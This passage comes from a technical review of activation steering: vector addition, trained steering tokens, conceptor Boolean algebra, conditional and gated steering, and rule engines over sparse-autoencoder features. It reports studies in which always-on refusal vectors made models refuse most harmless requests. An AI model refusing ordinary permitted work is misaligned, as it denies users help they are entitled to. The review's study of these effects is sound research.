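Addition should be most likely to work for traits that involve different aspects of a reply, such as its language and its length. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested this pair in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The language vector was the average activation on text in the target language minus the average on English text. The conciseness vector came from comparing prompts with and without an added request such as "Be concise". The two vectors were nearly perpendicular at most layers.

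As in the second experiment by van der Weij and colleagues, each vector had its own layer. The language vector worked best early in the model and the conciseness vector nearer the middle (layers 6 and 14 of the smallest Llama). The researchers then gave the models 70 English prompts and measured three things:

- **Language:** the share of replies that an automatic classifier identified as the target language with more than 95% confidence.
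- **Conciseness:** the average reduction in length compared with the unsteered reply.
- **Relevance:** a language model's rating of whether the reply was coherent and answered the question.

Adding the vectors for brevity and the target language steered both traits, which Kang and colleagues count as a success for plain addition. In Qwen 2.5 14B, most languages had high overall scores. But the results varied a lot between languages, and on average they were generally worse than those from asking for a brief answer in the target language.

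One reply that the paper presents as a success shows a weakness of the test. Asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is, the 8-billion-parameter Llama produced a single line of faulty German, saying roughly that vaccines protect against infections and that without infection there is no illness or pain. The reply is short and in German, so both vectors had their intended effect, but it never mentions herd immunity.

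The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three averages, so it doesn't measure how many replies were both short and in the right language. If all the replies were relevant, but half were in German at full length and half were in English at a tenth of their usual length, the score would be 0.57 even though no reply was both short and in German.

Even if two vectors don't interfere, their sum could miss features that appear only in texts with both traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* tests this with pairs of thinking styles, such as exploring possibilities and checking logic. It computes a joint vector for each pair from fictional characters who scored high or low on the two styles together, then tries to rebuild that vector from the two single-style vectors. Across 12 pairs, the matching single vectors did this better than unrelated ones but left a substantial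 part unexplained.

The remainder may not be specific to showing both behaviours at once. Each joint vector came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters, so part of it could be due to chance. The researchers also ranked the characters by the sum of their two scores, so a character with scores of 100 and 60 counted the same as one with 80 and 80. The paper leaves open whether the remainder affects the model's replies.

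### Training a token to mean "and"

If adding vectors doesn't reliably produce both behaviours, a model might instead learn to combine them from examples. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) does this with artificial tokens placed after the user's prompt. Each token is a list of numbers like the one the model uses for an ordinary word. Training adjusts only the tokens' numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

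The training has two stages. In the first, one copy of the model gets a prompt with a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", while another gets the same prompt with a new token in place of the instruction. Training adjusts the token until the second copy's next-word probabilities are close to the first copy's. The second stage keeps these tokens fixed and trains an "and" token, which goes between two of them. This time, the first copy gets both written instructions. An extra penalty keeps the "and" token nearly perpendicular to the others, so that it doesn't become another instruction about language or length.

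The study used 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering a reply's language, length, number of sentences and use of capital letters. Four of them, including German and a length of 70–90 words, were not used to train the "and" token. Unlike the studies above, this one counted the individual replies that met every requirement, which tests conjunction directly. The table gives the percentage of such replies for Qwen3 8B, and "new" combinations include at least one of the four behaviours not used in training.

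| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Tokens joined by the trained "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

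The trained "and" beat written instructions on new combinations by about five percentage points. It also worked for three behaviours, although it was trained only on pairs. But in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, tokens and instructions were about equal on new pairs, at 67.0% and 67.8%, while using both together gave 76.3%.

Adding vectors almost never produced replies that met the requirements. The few that did had an average quality of 1.1 out of 5, so the vectors had mostly broken the model's writing. The paper gives no results for the same vectors used one at a time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure came from combining them. Some of the requirements are also poorly suited to steering vectors. A vector can push toward longer or shorter replies, but a fixed push can overshoot a range such as "50 to 70 words".

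The tokens may do better because the model processes them together with the prompt. It can then tailor a short Spanish answer to the question, much as it does with written instructions. A steering vector, by contrast, shifts the activation by the same amount whatever the question.

Vector addition gives the same result for "A and B" as for "B and A", but the order of the tokens affects how well they work. With three behaviours, the success rates of the best and worst token orders differed by an average of 25.5 percentage points. For written instructions, the difference was 18.1 points. With four behaviours in Qwen3 14B, the difference for tokens grew to 60 points, and their average success rate was 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for instructions.

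### Can geometry predict interference?

Developers cannot yet tell from the angle between two vectors whether they will combine. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine successfully, but they compared too few combinations to establish this. They attribute the uneven results for language and conciseness to a slight overlap between the vectors in late layers. But they added the vectors in early and middle layers, and a small positive overlap should make the vectors slightly reinforce each other rather than conflict.

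Ogasawara and colleagues' results don't closely match the angles between vectors either. When vectors were added, changing the wealth-seeking coefficient shifted the corrigibility score by 1.29, although the cosine between the two traits' vectors was only 0.30. Changing the power-seeking coefficient shifted the wealth-seeking score by 0.78, with a cosine of 0.73. The comparison is rough because some traits have a wider range of scores than others.

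In a much larger study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured side effects directly by scoring 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours had a steering vector that reliably changed that behaviour. The researchers applied these vectors one at a time, at five strengths, to 96 prompts ranging from coding problems to complaints from angry users. Another language model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers calculated how much the rating of one rose or fell as they steered more strongly toward the other.

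Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation. Many vectors made replies either more elaborate or more terse, which changed several behaviours at once, such as depth of explanation and taking initiative.

The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects. Refined versions of this measure explained at most 23%, and the best version differed between models. Developers might care most about side effects on refusals, but a vector's cosine with the refusal vector had no positive correlation with its effect on refusals, so a low cosine doesn't show that steering will leave them unchanged.

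Part of the problem is that two steering vectors can affect each other's behaviours in opposite ways. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each vector significantly affected the other's behaviour, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

A symmetric measure of similarity, such as cosine, cannot predict both effects in such a pair, because it gives the same value for a with b as for b with a. A forecast based on it must therefore be the same in both directions. If the true effects are x and y, the best single forecast is their average, which leaves a total squared error of (x − y)²/2. For effects of 0.3 and −0.3, the best forecast is zero, which is the same as predicting no effect. For effects of 0.4 and 0.2, it is 0.3, which is close to both.

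Opposite signs can't fully explain why the cosine predicts these effects badly, because the signs agreed in 74–82% of the pairs where each vector affected the other's behaviour. A symmetric measure could in principle have predicted those signs. The cosine also does badly because it compares the two vectors where they enter the model and doesn't account for what later layers do with them. For example, if a and b are perpendicular, their cosine is zero, but by the end of the model adding a could still raise behaviour B by 0.5 and adding b could lower behaviour A by 0.5.

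Ong and colleagues therefore forecast side effects by estimating what the later layers do. From ordinary unsteered text, they learn how a change at the steering layer usually affects activations four or five layers later. They apply this estimate to the steering vector, then use a probe for each behaviour to predict whether it will rise or fall. Because the steering vector is applied at the earlier layer and the probe at the later one, the predicted effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of steering B on A. For side effects that the method flagged as large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall in 68–78% of cases.

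The study measured the side effects of single vectors and never applied two at once. If those side effects added up, steering toward both thoroughness and admitting uncertainty would help the model admit uncertainty but hinder thoroughness, and a developer could compensate by giving thoroughness a larger coefficient. The study doesn't show that they add up. Its results are also averages over replies, which can't show whether both behaviours occur in the same reply. But every reply has a score for all 67 behaviours, so the same procedure with two vectors would show how many replies had both.

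## Can "and", "or" and "not" be defined on subspaces instead?

Vector addition can't distinguish "and" from "or", and adding two trait vectors often weakens both traits. Some researchers therefore represent a concept by a subspace, such as a line or plane through zero. Subspaces have natural, distinct versions of "and", "or" and "not".

*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) defines "A and B" as the intersection of subspaces A and B, which contains every vector in both. "A or B" contains every sum of a vector from A and a vector from B. "Not A" contains every vector perpendicular to A, as in Widdows's orthogonal negation. In the paper's example, "man on a boat" is a plane containing the directions x₁ and x₂, and "is fishing" is a plane containing x₁ and x₃. The two planes meet in the line along x₁, which represents "man fishing on a boat".

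Exact intersections are hard to use with measured activations. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two planes through zero usually meet only at zero, even if they almost coincide, so "A and B" would be empty for two nearly identical concepts. Conceptors address this by keeping each direction to some degree instead of keeping it fully or deleting it.

### How to build a conceptor

*Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014) introduced conceptors for networks that feed their own state back into themselves at every step. In a demonstration from a shorter introduction, *Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014), one network of 1,000 neurons stored 15 patterns of human movement, and switching the conceptor changed which pattern it reproduced.

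The first step is to collect activations x from texts with the concept and compute their correlation matrix R, the average of x·xᵀ. Each entry of R is the average product of two entries of the activation. R has a set of perpendicular main directions, each with a number σ, the average squared size of the activations' components along that direction. The conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the matrix that leaves every activation unchanged and α is a setting called the aperture. Along each main direction, C multiplies the activation's component by

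c = σ / (σ + α⁻²).

With an aperture of 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 0.9 of its component, one with σ = 1 keeps 0.5, and one with σ = 1/9 keeps 0.1. Raising the aperture to 3 increases the fraction kept at σ = 1 from 0.5 to 0.9.

The formula comes from choosing C to minimise the average of ‖x − Cx‖² over the collected activations x, plus α⁻² times the sum of C's squared entries. The first term penalises changes to the activations, and the second penalises large entries in C. For a single direction, this means minimising σ(1 − c)² + α⁻²c², and setting the derivative to zero gives the expression for c.

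A conceptor C steers a model by replacing an activation h with Ch, usually multiplied by a strength β, or with a mix of Ch and h. Unlike a steering vector, a conceptor only rescales components the activation already has, so Ch is zero if h has no component along any direction that C keeps.

### The three operations

Jaeger defines them as

- NOT C = I − C
- A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

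The last line is De Morgan's law. If two conceptors have the same main directions, the operations apply to each direction separately, and factors a and b give an AND of ab / (a + b − ab):

| Factor in A | Factor in B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

AND keeps a direction only if both conceptors keep it, while OR keeps it if either does. OR is the conceptor computed from the sum of the two correlation matrices, which is much like merging the two sets of activations. For example, at an aperture of 1, a factor of 0.9 corresponds to σ = 9. Adding two of these gives σ = 18, which corresponds to a factor of 18/19, the 0.95 in the first row.

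These operations obey more laws of logic than vector addition does. Jaeger proves that order and grouping don't matter, that double negation cancels out, and that both of De Morgan's laws hold while AND and OR remain distinct. But repeating an input still changes the result, since 0.9 AND 0.9 is 0.82. The law that "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)" also fails.

A contradiction also isn't empty. The last row of the table can be read as "A and not A", because NOT turns 0.5 into 0.5, and a third of the component remains. That is the worst case. A direction with a factor of 0.9 has a factor of 0.1 in the negation, and "A and not A" keeps only 0.10 of it. If every factor were exactly 0 or 1, contradictions would be empty and repetition would change nothing, but the intersections would become fragile again.

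### Shared directions and joint behaviour

A developer who asks for "happy and wedding" wants text that is both, but even a perfect intersection of subspaces keeps only the directions they share. Suppose happy texts vary mainly along one direction and wedding texts along a perpendicular one, so that the happy conceptor scales the two directions by (0.9, 0.1) and the wedding conceptor scales them by (0.1, 0.9). Their AND scales both directions by about 0.10, which removes most of the happiness and most of the wedding content from a happy wedding speech at (1, 1). OR would keep 0.90 of each.

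This is because a stricter condition fits fewer texts, but those texts have more features. Few texts are both happy and about weddings, but each one has both happy and wedding features. Intersecting the subspaces keeps only the features that happy texts and wedding texts share, and unrelated concepts may share almost none. The fishing example works because its scheme gives narrower concepts smaller subspaces. Park, Choe and colleagues instead represent a narrower concept as the broader one plus an extra part m, so mammal = animal + m.

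AND therefore tends to produce a more general concept. Applied to "dog" and "cat", it would keep what they share as pets rather than describe an animal that is both. OR doesn't require two traits either. It would leave a happy text unrelated to weddings at (0.9, 0), because a filter can't add a missing component.

The algebra also fails to produce the requested behaviour when the request is for jokes and medical advice, but no jokes in medical advice. Vector addition could only express "neither". Conceptors can distinguish "not both" from "neither", since with the factors above, NOT (A AND B) keeps 0.90 of each direction, while NOT A AND NOT B keeps 0.10. But the "not both" filter only scales a joking medical answer from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9), so the answer still contains the joke.

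AND-NOT, which keeps one concept and excludes another, may be more useful. Suppose the dog conceptor has factors of 0.9 for pet features and 0.9 for features specific to dogs, and the cat conceptor has 0.9 and 0.1. Then "dog AND NOT cat" has factors of 0.10 and 0.82, so it isolates the features specific to dogs. Its negation has factors of 0.90 and 0.18, so it keeps the pet features and removes most of those specific to dogs. The chatbot for the pet shop that has run out of dogs needs this kind of "not". Building it requires examples of a suitable alternative, such as cats. Nobody seems to have tested it in a language model.

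### Experiments with combined conceptors

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied the method to activation steering. They built a conceptor for each of several tasks from research on function vectors, such as giving a word's opposite. For three tasks that required two steps, they combined pairs of conceptors with AND and reported better results in GPT-J than from averaging the two steering vectors. Prompts for different word tasks share a format, so their activations probably also share directions, which AND may have kept.

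In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested AND and AND-NOT on broader concepts in Gemma 2 2B. They computed each conceptor from a single correlation matrix covering 100 pairs of sentences with opposite positions, such as positive and negative sentiment, so the sentiment conceptor represents both positive and negative sentiment.

The researchers chose two pairs of concepts based on how much their subspaces overlap. They measured overlap by projecting the main directions of one concept onto those of the other and averaging the squared lengths of the results. The overlap was about 0.19 for politics and sentiment, and about 0.50 for views on abortion and LGBTQ rights. They expected AND to have little effect on the first pair and more on the second.

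Each pair had 300 questions with four answers, one expressing both concepts, one for each concept alone, and one neutral. This is the four-cell test in multiple-choice form. The table gives the average probability of an answer before and after steering:

| Operation | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics AND sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| | Politics only | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.23 |
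| Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| | Neutral | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| | LGBTQ rights only | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The last operation worked best. It moved both answers in the intended direction, and the model picked the abortion-only answer on 30% of questions instead of 19%.

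The other results are weaker than they look. AND raised the probability of the "both" answer by 0.06 for politics and sentiment and by 0.05 for the other pair, so greater overlap did not bring a larger gain. For politics and sentiment, the probability of "politics only" also rose, and the model did not choose the "both" answer more often. "Sentiment AND NOT politics" should have made political answers less likely, but the combined probability of the two answers with political content was 0.54 before steering and 0.55 after. The gain for "sentiment only" therefore came from the neutral answer.

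The contrast in overlap is also smaller in a separate measurement at layer 15, which gives 0.28 and 0.53 instead of 0.19 and 0.50. Some of the overlap may have little to do with the concepts, because the researchers didn't subtract the average activation before computing the correlation matrix. If one of the ten directions they compared is common to all English sentences, it adds 0.1 to every overlap.

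The formula for AND also requires each conceptor to have an inverse, and a conceptor computed from 200 sentences has none. It keeps at most 200 of the 2,304 directions in Gemma 2 2B's activations and multiplies the rest by zero. Jaeger's general definition of AND then keeps only what lies in both subspaces, but two 200-dimensional subspaces in such a large space would ordinarily share only the zero vector. A program has to approximate, and the result depends on how it does so. AND-NOT avoids the problem because NOT C keeps at least a little of every direction. This could be one reason AND-NOT has larger effects.

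Effects of 0.05 are hard to interpret when they come from only two pairs of concepts in one small model, with the best setting reported for each method. The comparison also leaves out the sum of two steering vectors, so it can't show whether AND combines concepts better than addition does. Choosing a ready-made answer that expresses two concepts is also easier than writing one.

### A conceptor cannot choose a pole

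A conceptor by itself can't make text happy instead of sad. Reversing the sign of every activation leaves its correlation matrix unchanged, because (−x)(−x)ᵀ = x·xᵀ. For example, happy texts with an activation of 3 and sad texts with an activation of −3 both give σ = 9, and so the same conceptor. Multiplying by the conceptor's factor of 0.9 and a strength of 2 then moves a happy activation from 1 to 1.8 and a sad one from −1 to −1.8.

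The effect on a model's political answers fits this. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B chose the left-leaning answer on 70% of questions, the right-leaning one on 22% and a neutral one on the rest. The politics conceptor raised the left-leaning share to 84% and eliminated neutral answers, leaving 16% right-leaning. When the prompt began with "You are a republican", the conceptor raised the left-leaning share from 50% to 54% and the right-leaning share from 44% to 46%. It made the model more political in both cases, and which way its answers leaned depended mostly on the model and the prompt.

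This can be an advantage if the aim is to strengthen whatever tone a text already has. For each prompt, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues checked whether steering strengthened the prompt's own sentiment compared with the unsteered reply:

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive minus negative vector | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
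| Negative minus positive vector | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The conceptor has the best overall figure, but an operator who knew each prompt's tone could average 0.68 by using the first vector on positive prompts and the second on negative ones.

In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the same group edited activations from five models and used a fixed classifier to score how strongly each edited activation expressed its own side of a concept. Adding the difference of means raised the score by 0.29 for one side and lowered it by 0.29 for the other. A conceptor with 20 directions raised it for both sides in all 30 conditions, but only by about 0.03.

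If we measure activations from a reference point m, the formula becomes m + C(h − m). If m lies among happy texts, shrinking the distance to m makes other texts happier. The vector m, rather than the conceptor, then determines whether texts become happier or sadder.

### How much the matrix contributes

A reference point and a strength setting can produce effects that look like the work of the conceptor. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this for NOT. They built conceptors for seven traits, including sycophancy and optimism, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. To suppress a trait, they replaced h with

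m + β(I − C)(h − m),

where m is the average activation of replies with the trait and β is 2. The aperture was 0.05. Postmus and Abreu had used the same two settings in GPT-J.

With these settings, the filter amplified every direction. The largest factor in any of the 21 conceptors was 0.17, so NOT kept at least 0.83 of every direction, and doubling that with β = 2 gave at least 1.66. When β is 2, a direction shrinks only if the conceptor keeps more than half of it.

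They then deleted C from the formula, leaving h + (h − m), which moves each activation away from the trait's average. On four of the traits, they compared 480 pairs of replies written with and without C. The replies differed in 285 pairs, but C did not consistently suppress the trait further. The average differences for each model and trait ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points out of 100, and none was clearly distinguishable from zero.

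A larger aperture could give a different result. At an aperture of 2, all 21 filters damped at least one direction, but Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate text at that setting. Even then, NOT would not erase the trait, because I − C only shrinks directions and a newly trained linear classifier can compensate by giving them more weight. At the original aperture, such classifiers detected the traits with 89% accuracy both before and after the filter, compared with 66% after LEACE.

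The evidence for using single conceptors is stronger than the evidence for combining them. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, single conceptors did better than two kinds of added vector on 500 new prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With conceptors, the steered reply expressed sentiment more strongly than the unsteered one on 68% of prompts, compared with 56% for either kind of vector. The advantage was only 3 percentage points for politics and 4 for depression.

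Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also found that mixing the filtered activation with the original produced fewer degenerate outputs, which they defined as replies averaging more than twice the normal length, usually because the text had become repetitive. This happened in 13% of settings, compared with 30% for a difference-of-means vector and 58% for adding the average activation of all the training sentences. Mixing changes the activation gently because it can only shrink its components along the main directions. But the effect was typically weak, and the median setting strengthened sentiment on only 40% of prompts. Replacing the original activation completely raised this to 52% but produced degenerate text in 38% of settings, more than the difference-of-means vector did.

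In their follow-up, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had a language model judge whether steered replies expressed the intended side of a concept more strongly than unsteered ones. Conceptors won 47% of comparisons and adding difference-of-means vectors won 13%, with ties counted as failures. Simply prompting the model won 74%. A conceptor reduced to its strongest direction did as well as the full one, winning 50%, but the AND of two such single-direction filters is zero unless their directions coincide, so AND is of no use for them. The researchers write that the effects of Boolean combinations on meaning still need direct experiments.

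## Can conditions and exceptions be expressed by switching vectors on and off?

A steering vector or a conceptor performs the same operation on every activation, but many instructions apply only in some circumstances. A company might want its email assistant to be formal with clients and casual with colleagues. Adding a "formal" vector and a "casual" vector can't express this, because the sum contains no information about which tone goes with which reader.

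### What a fixed sum leaves out

Attaching each property to the right thing is called binding. Suppose the company also has vectors for "client" and "colleague". The instruction to be formal with clients and casual with colleagues then becomes formal + client + casual + colleague. The reverse instruction has the same four terms, so it has the same sum.

Adding vectors also loses scope, meaning which part of an instruction a word like "or" covers. "Polite, and either brief or funny" rules out a rude joke, while "either polite and brief, or funny" allows one. If "and" and "or" both become plus signs, both instructions become polite + brief + funny. Similarly, turning "use first names unless the reader is a client" into first names − client pushes the model away from the idea of a client, when the use of first names should depend on whether the reader is one.

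Suppose a company wants its emails to be formal for clients and informal for colleagues. The first number in an activation measures formality, and the second identifies the reader, with 1 for a client and −1 for a colleague. The unsteered emails are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the company wants them at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The client email needs a shift of (1, 0) and the colleague email a shift of (−1, 0). The best single shift for both is the average, zero, which would change neither email. Multiplying (1, 0) by the activation's second number would give both shifts, but then the coefficient depends on the activation.

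A fixed vector might still work if it triggered a conditional procedure in later layers, as function vectors trigger tasks. But single task vectors did badly on two-way tasks, such as changing uppercase letters to lowercase and lowercase letters to uppercase.

### Testing the prompt before steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put the condition in a separate test. Their method uses a condition vector to recognise a type of prompt and a behaviour vector, which is an ordinary steering vector, to change the reply. To make a model refuse only harmful requests, they proceed as follows:

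1. Run the model on 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and average the activations over each prompt. The main direction in which these averages vary is the condition vector.
2. Compute the behaviour vector in a similar way from instructions followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a helpful answer.
3. When a user sends a prompt, project its activation onto the condition vector at a chosen layer, and measure the cosine similarity between the activation and the projection.
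4. If the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold, add the behaviour vector throughout the reply. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

A search over the training prompts determines the layer, the similarity threshold, and whether prompts above or below that threshold are classed as harmful. The correct side isn't obvious in advance, because the formula gives an activation and its exact opposite the same similarity. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the test classed a prompt as harmful if the similarity was below 0.048. In Zephyr, the similarity had to be above 0.558.

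Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of requests refused without steering, with the behaviour vector always on, and with the vector on only when the condition is met.

| Model | Harmful: none | Always on | Conditional | Harmless: none | Always on | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 | 100 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
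| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 81 | 3 |
| Danube 3 | 46 | 77 | 70 | 1 | 46 | 2 |
| OLMo | 53 | 93 | 86 | 5 | 90 | 6 |
| Zephyr | 36 | 99 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 92 | 2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 26 | 99 | 83 | 2 | 99 | 3 |

With the vector always on, most models refused nearly everything. Applying it only when the condition was met kept most of the extra refusals of harmful requests and added at most 7 percentage points to refusals of harmless ones. The absolute rates are less certain, because the researchers counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal", "harm" or "violence" as a refusal, even if the model carried out a harmful request while noting that the act was illegal.

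### Ordinary logic over test results

Once each test gives a yes or a no, a program can combine the answers exactly. "A or B" applies the vector if either test passes, "A and B" if both do, and "not A" if test A fails. These operations follow laws of logic that vector addition does not: repeating a test doesn't change the result, "A and not A" never passes, and "not both" differs from "neither".

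A developer who wants no jokes in medical advice can subtract the joke vector only when the prompt asks for medical advice. The email rule becomes "if the reader is a client, add formal; otherwise, if the reader is a colleague, add casual". The word "otherwise" means the second condition is checked only if the first is false. Without it, a reader who is both a client and a colleague would trigger both vectors, which might cancel out.

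Lee and colleagues tried "or" and "not" on prompts about hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health and crime. One rule made a model refuse a prompt if it involved hate speech or asked for a legal opinion. To restrict a model to one subject, such as health, they reversed the comparison in the test for that subject, so the model refused any prompt the test did not identify as being about that subject. The model also refused prompts on subjects missing from the training data, including gambling and malware, because the rule doesn't rely on a list of subjects to exclude.

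Restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was very different from the others, such as hate speech, than when it was more similar to them, such as legal opinions. Rules that added refusals for some subjects and rules that removed them for others also tended to weaken each other. Applying the rules with exact logic can't prevent this, because they still act through vectors in the same model.

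### Adjusting the strength at every token

Lee and colleagues' method checks the prompt once and then treats the whole reply in the same way. An email to a client with a note for a colleague at the end would need the tone to change partway through. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead compute a new coefficient for every token and layer:

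h + (u·h + b)·v.

Here v is the steering vector, and training adjusts only u and b. In the email example, u = (0, 1), b = 0 and v = (1, 0) give the right shift for both readers. In one demonstration, the method shifted the sentiment of two fields in the same structured reply in opposite directions and left a third, copied field unchanged. A fixed coefficient can't bind different shifts to different fields within one output.

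Training u and b used only ten example replies for each of 11 tasks. With difference-of-means vectors, average accuracy rose from 69% to 82% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 76% to 78% in Llama 3.1 8B. With another kind of vector, the gain was 34 percentage points on step-by-step mathematics and less than 2 on positive sentiment.

The concept's direction may matter less than these gains suggest. Steering Qwen along a random direction gave 72% accuracy with trained coefficients and 32% with a fixed one. A rival method that uses a probe to decide when to steer did about as well as fixed steering. But every test prompt called for the target behaviour, so a method got no credit for leaving other prompts alone.

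*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives each trait its own gate, which multiplies that trait's vector by a number between 0 and 1 at every token. Training penalises gates that open on already acceptable text. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic text and 0.08 on neutral text, so the method mostly avoids the unnecessary changes that a fixed vector makes.

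In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 50% to 62% on a test of truthfulness, from 48% to 58% on toxicity and from 52% to 60% on bias. Removing the penalty for opening gates on acceptable text lowered the truthfulness score by 4.6 percentage points, while removing the penalty that keeps the vectors nearly perpendicular lowered it by 2.3. Limiting when the vectors are applied therefore seems to have mattered more than the angles between them. The tests measured each trait separately, though.

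*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes K-Steering, a method that lets the direction change as well as the strength. It trains a small neural network to score an activation for several styles, then moves the activation along the gradient that raises the average score of the wanted styles and lowers that of the unwanted ones. One network can handle any combination of those styles, but Ghasemi and colleagues note that the set of styles is fixed when the network is trained.

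K-Steering's gradient differs from the one derived earlier for the complement because it uses raw scores instead of probabilities. Its push against an unwanted style therefore doesn't necessarily fade when the style is absent. With a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would reduce to adding a fixed vector.

Oozeer and colleagues measured how much steering raised a separate classifier's probabilities for the wanted conversational tones. In OLMo 2 7B, their method raised the probabilities by 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three, compared with 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04 for averaged vectors. Averaged vectors did better for pairs of tones in Mistral 7B. A language model that judged the replies agreed with the classifier about which method was better in only 10 of 15 comparisons, even though the researchers had picked cases where the classifier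 found the largest differences.

They also describe a "projection removal" that subtracts twice the component along the gradient, which reverses the component instead of deleting it. A component of −3 becomes 3, so an activation that already points away from the unwanted style can end up pointing toward it. A gate that skipped negative components would prevent this.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev and Pham, 2026) presents another method, which changes each activation according to its position relative to two sets of examples. The difference of means is a special case, and the general method can follow curved boundaries between the sets.

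### Training gates to work together

Gates that work individually can fail when combined, because each one receives activations that the other vectors have already changed. To address this, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) train the gates jointly while all the vectors are active (*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*). They paired nine languages with 14 behaviours in nine models. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the language, behaviour and relevance scores.

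| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Fixed vectors | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

Gates trained together also did less damage to general knowledge than fixed vectors did. In two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was 71% without steering, 64% with these gates and 42% with fixed vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the jointly trained gates acted strongly at the same time more often than separately trained gates did. Their coefficients had the same sign in 39% of cases, compared with 71% for separately trained gates.

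However, each combination needs its own training, so developers lose the freedom to combine vectors that made vector arithmetic appealing. The gates also contain no rule that someone could read and check. When Gurgurov and colleagues tried to reproduce Nguyen and colleagues' method, the second trait often hardly changed, though they don't conclude that the method fails in general.

It is unclear whether such methods work better than telling the model what to do in a prompt. Gurgurov and colleagues' gates beat prompting by 10 points. But *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested several activation steering methods on two models and found that none had a better trade-off between intended effects and side effects than prompting on either model.

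### How detector errors add up

Some systems, such as *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025), apply explicit rules to concepts detected in a model's activations. *ActivationReasoning* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features, many of which match recognisable concepts. When the features for a concept pass a threshold, the program treats the concept as a true statement. A separate rule engine then draws conclusions, such as inferring "Golden Gate Bridge" from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", and the program can steer the model toward them.

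On logic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from about 51% to 95%, whether the puzzle took one step or five. The larger 70-billion-parameter Llama, without the rule engine, scored 96% on one-step puzzles but only 62% on five-step ones. But the researchers had given the puzzles' rules to the engine, which did the deduction, so the logic is in the program around the model. That program can use only the detectors' output. On 14 categories of unsafe text, the best version's detectors averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranged from 62% for misinformation to 95% for animal abuse.

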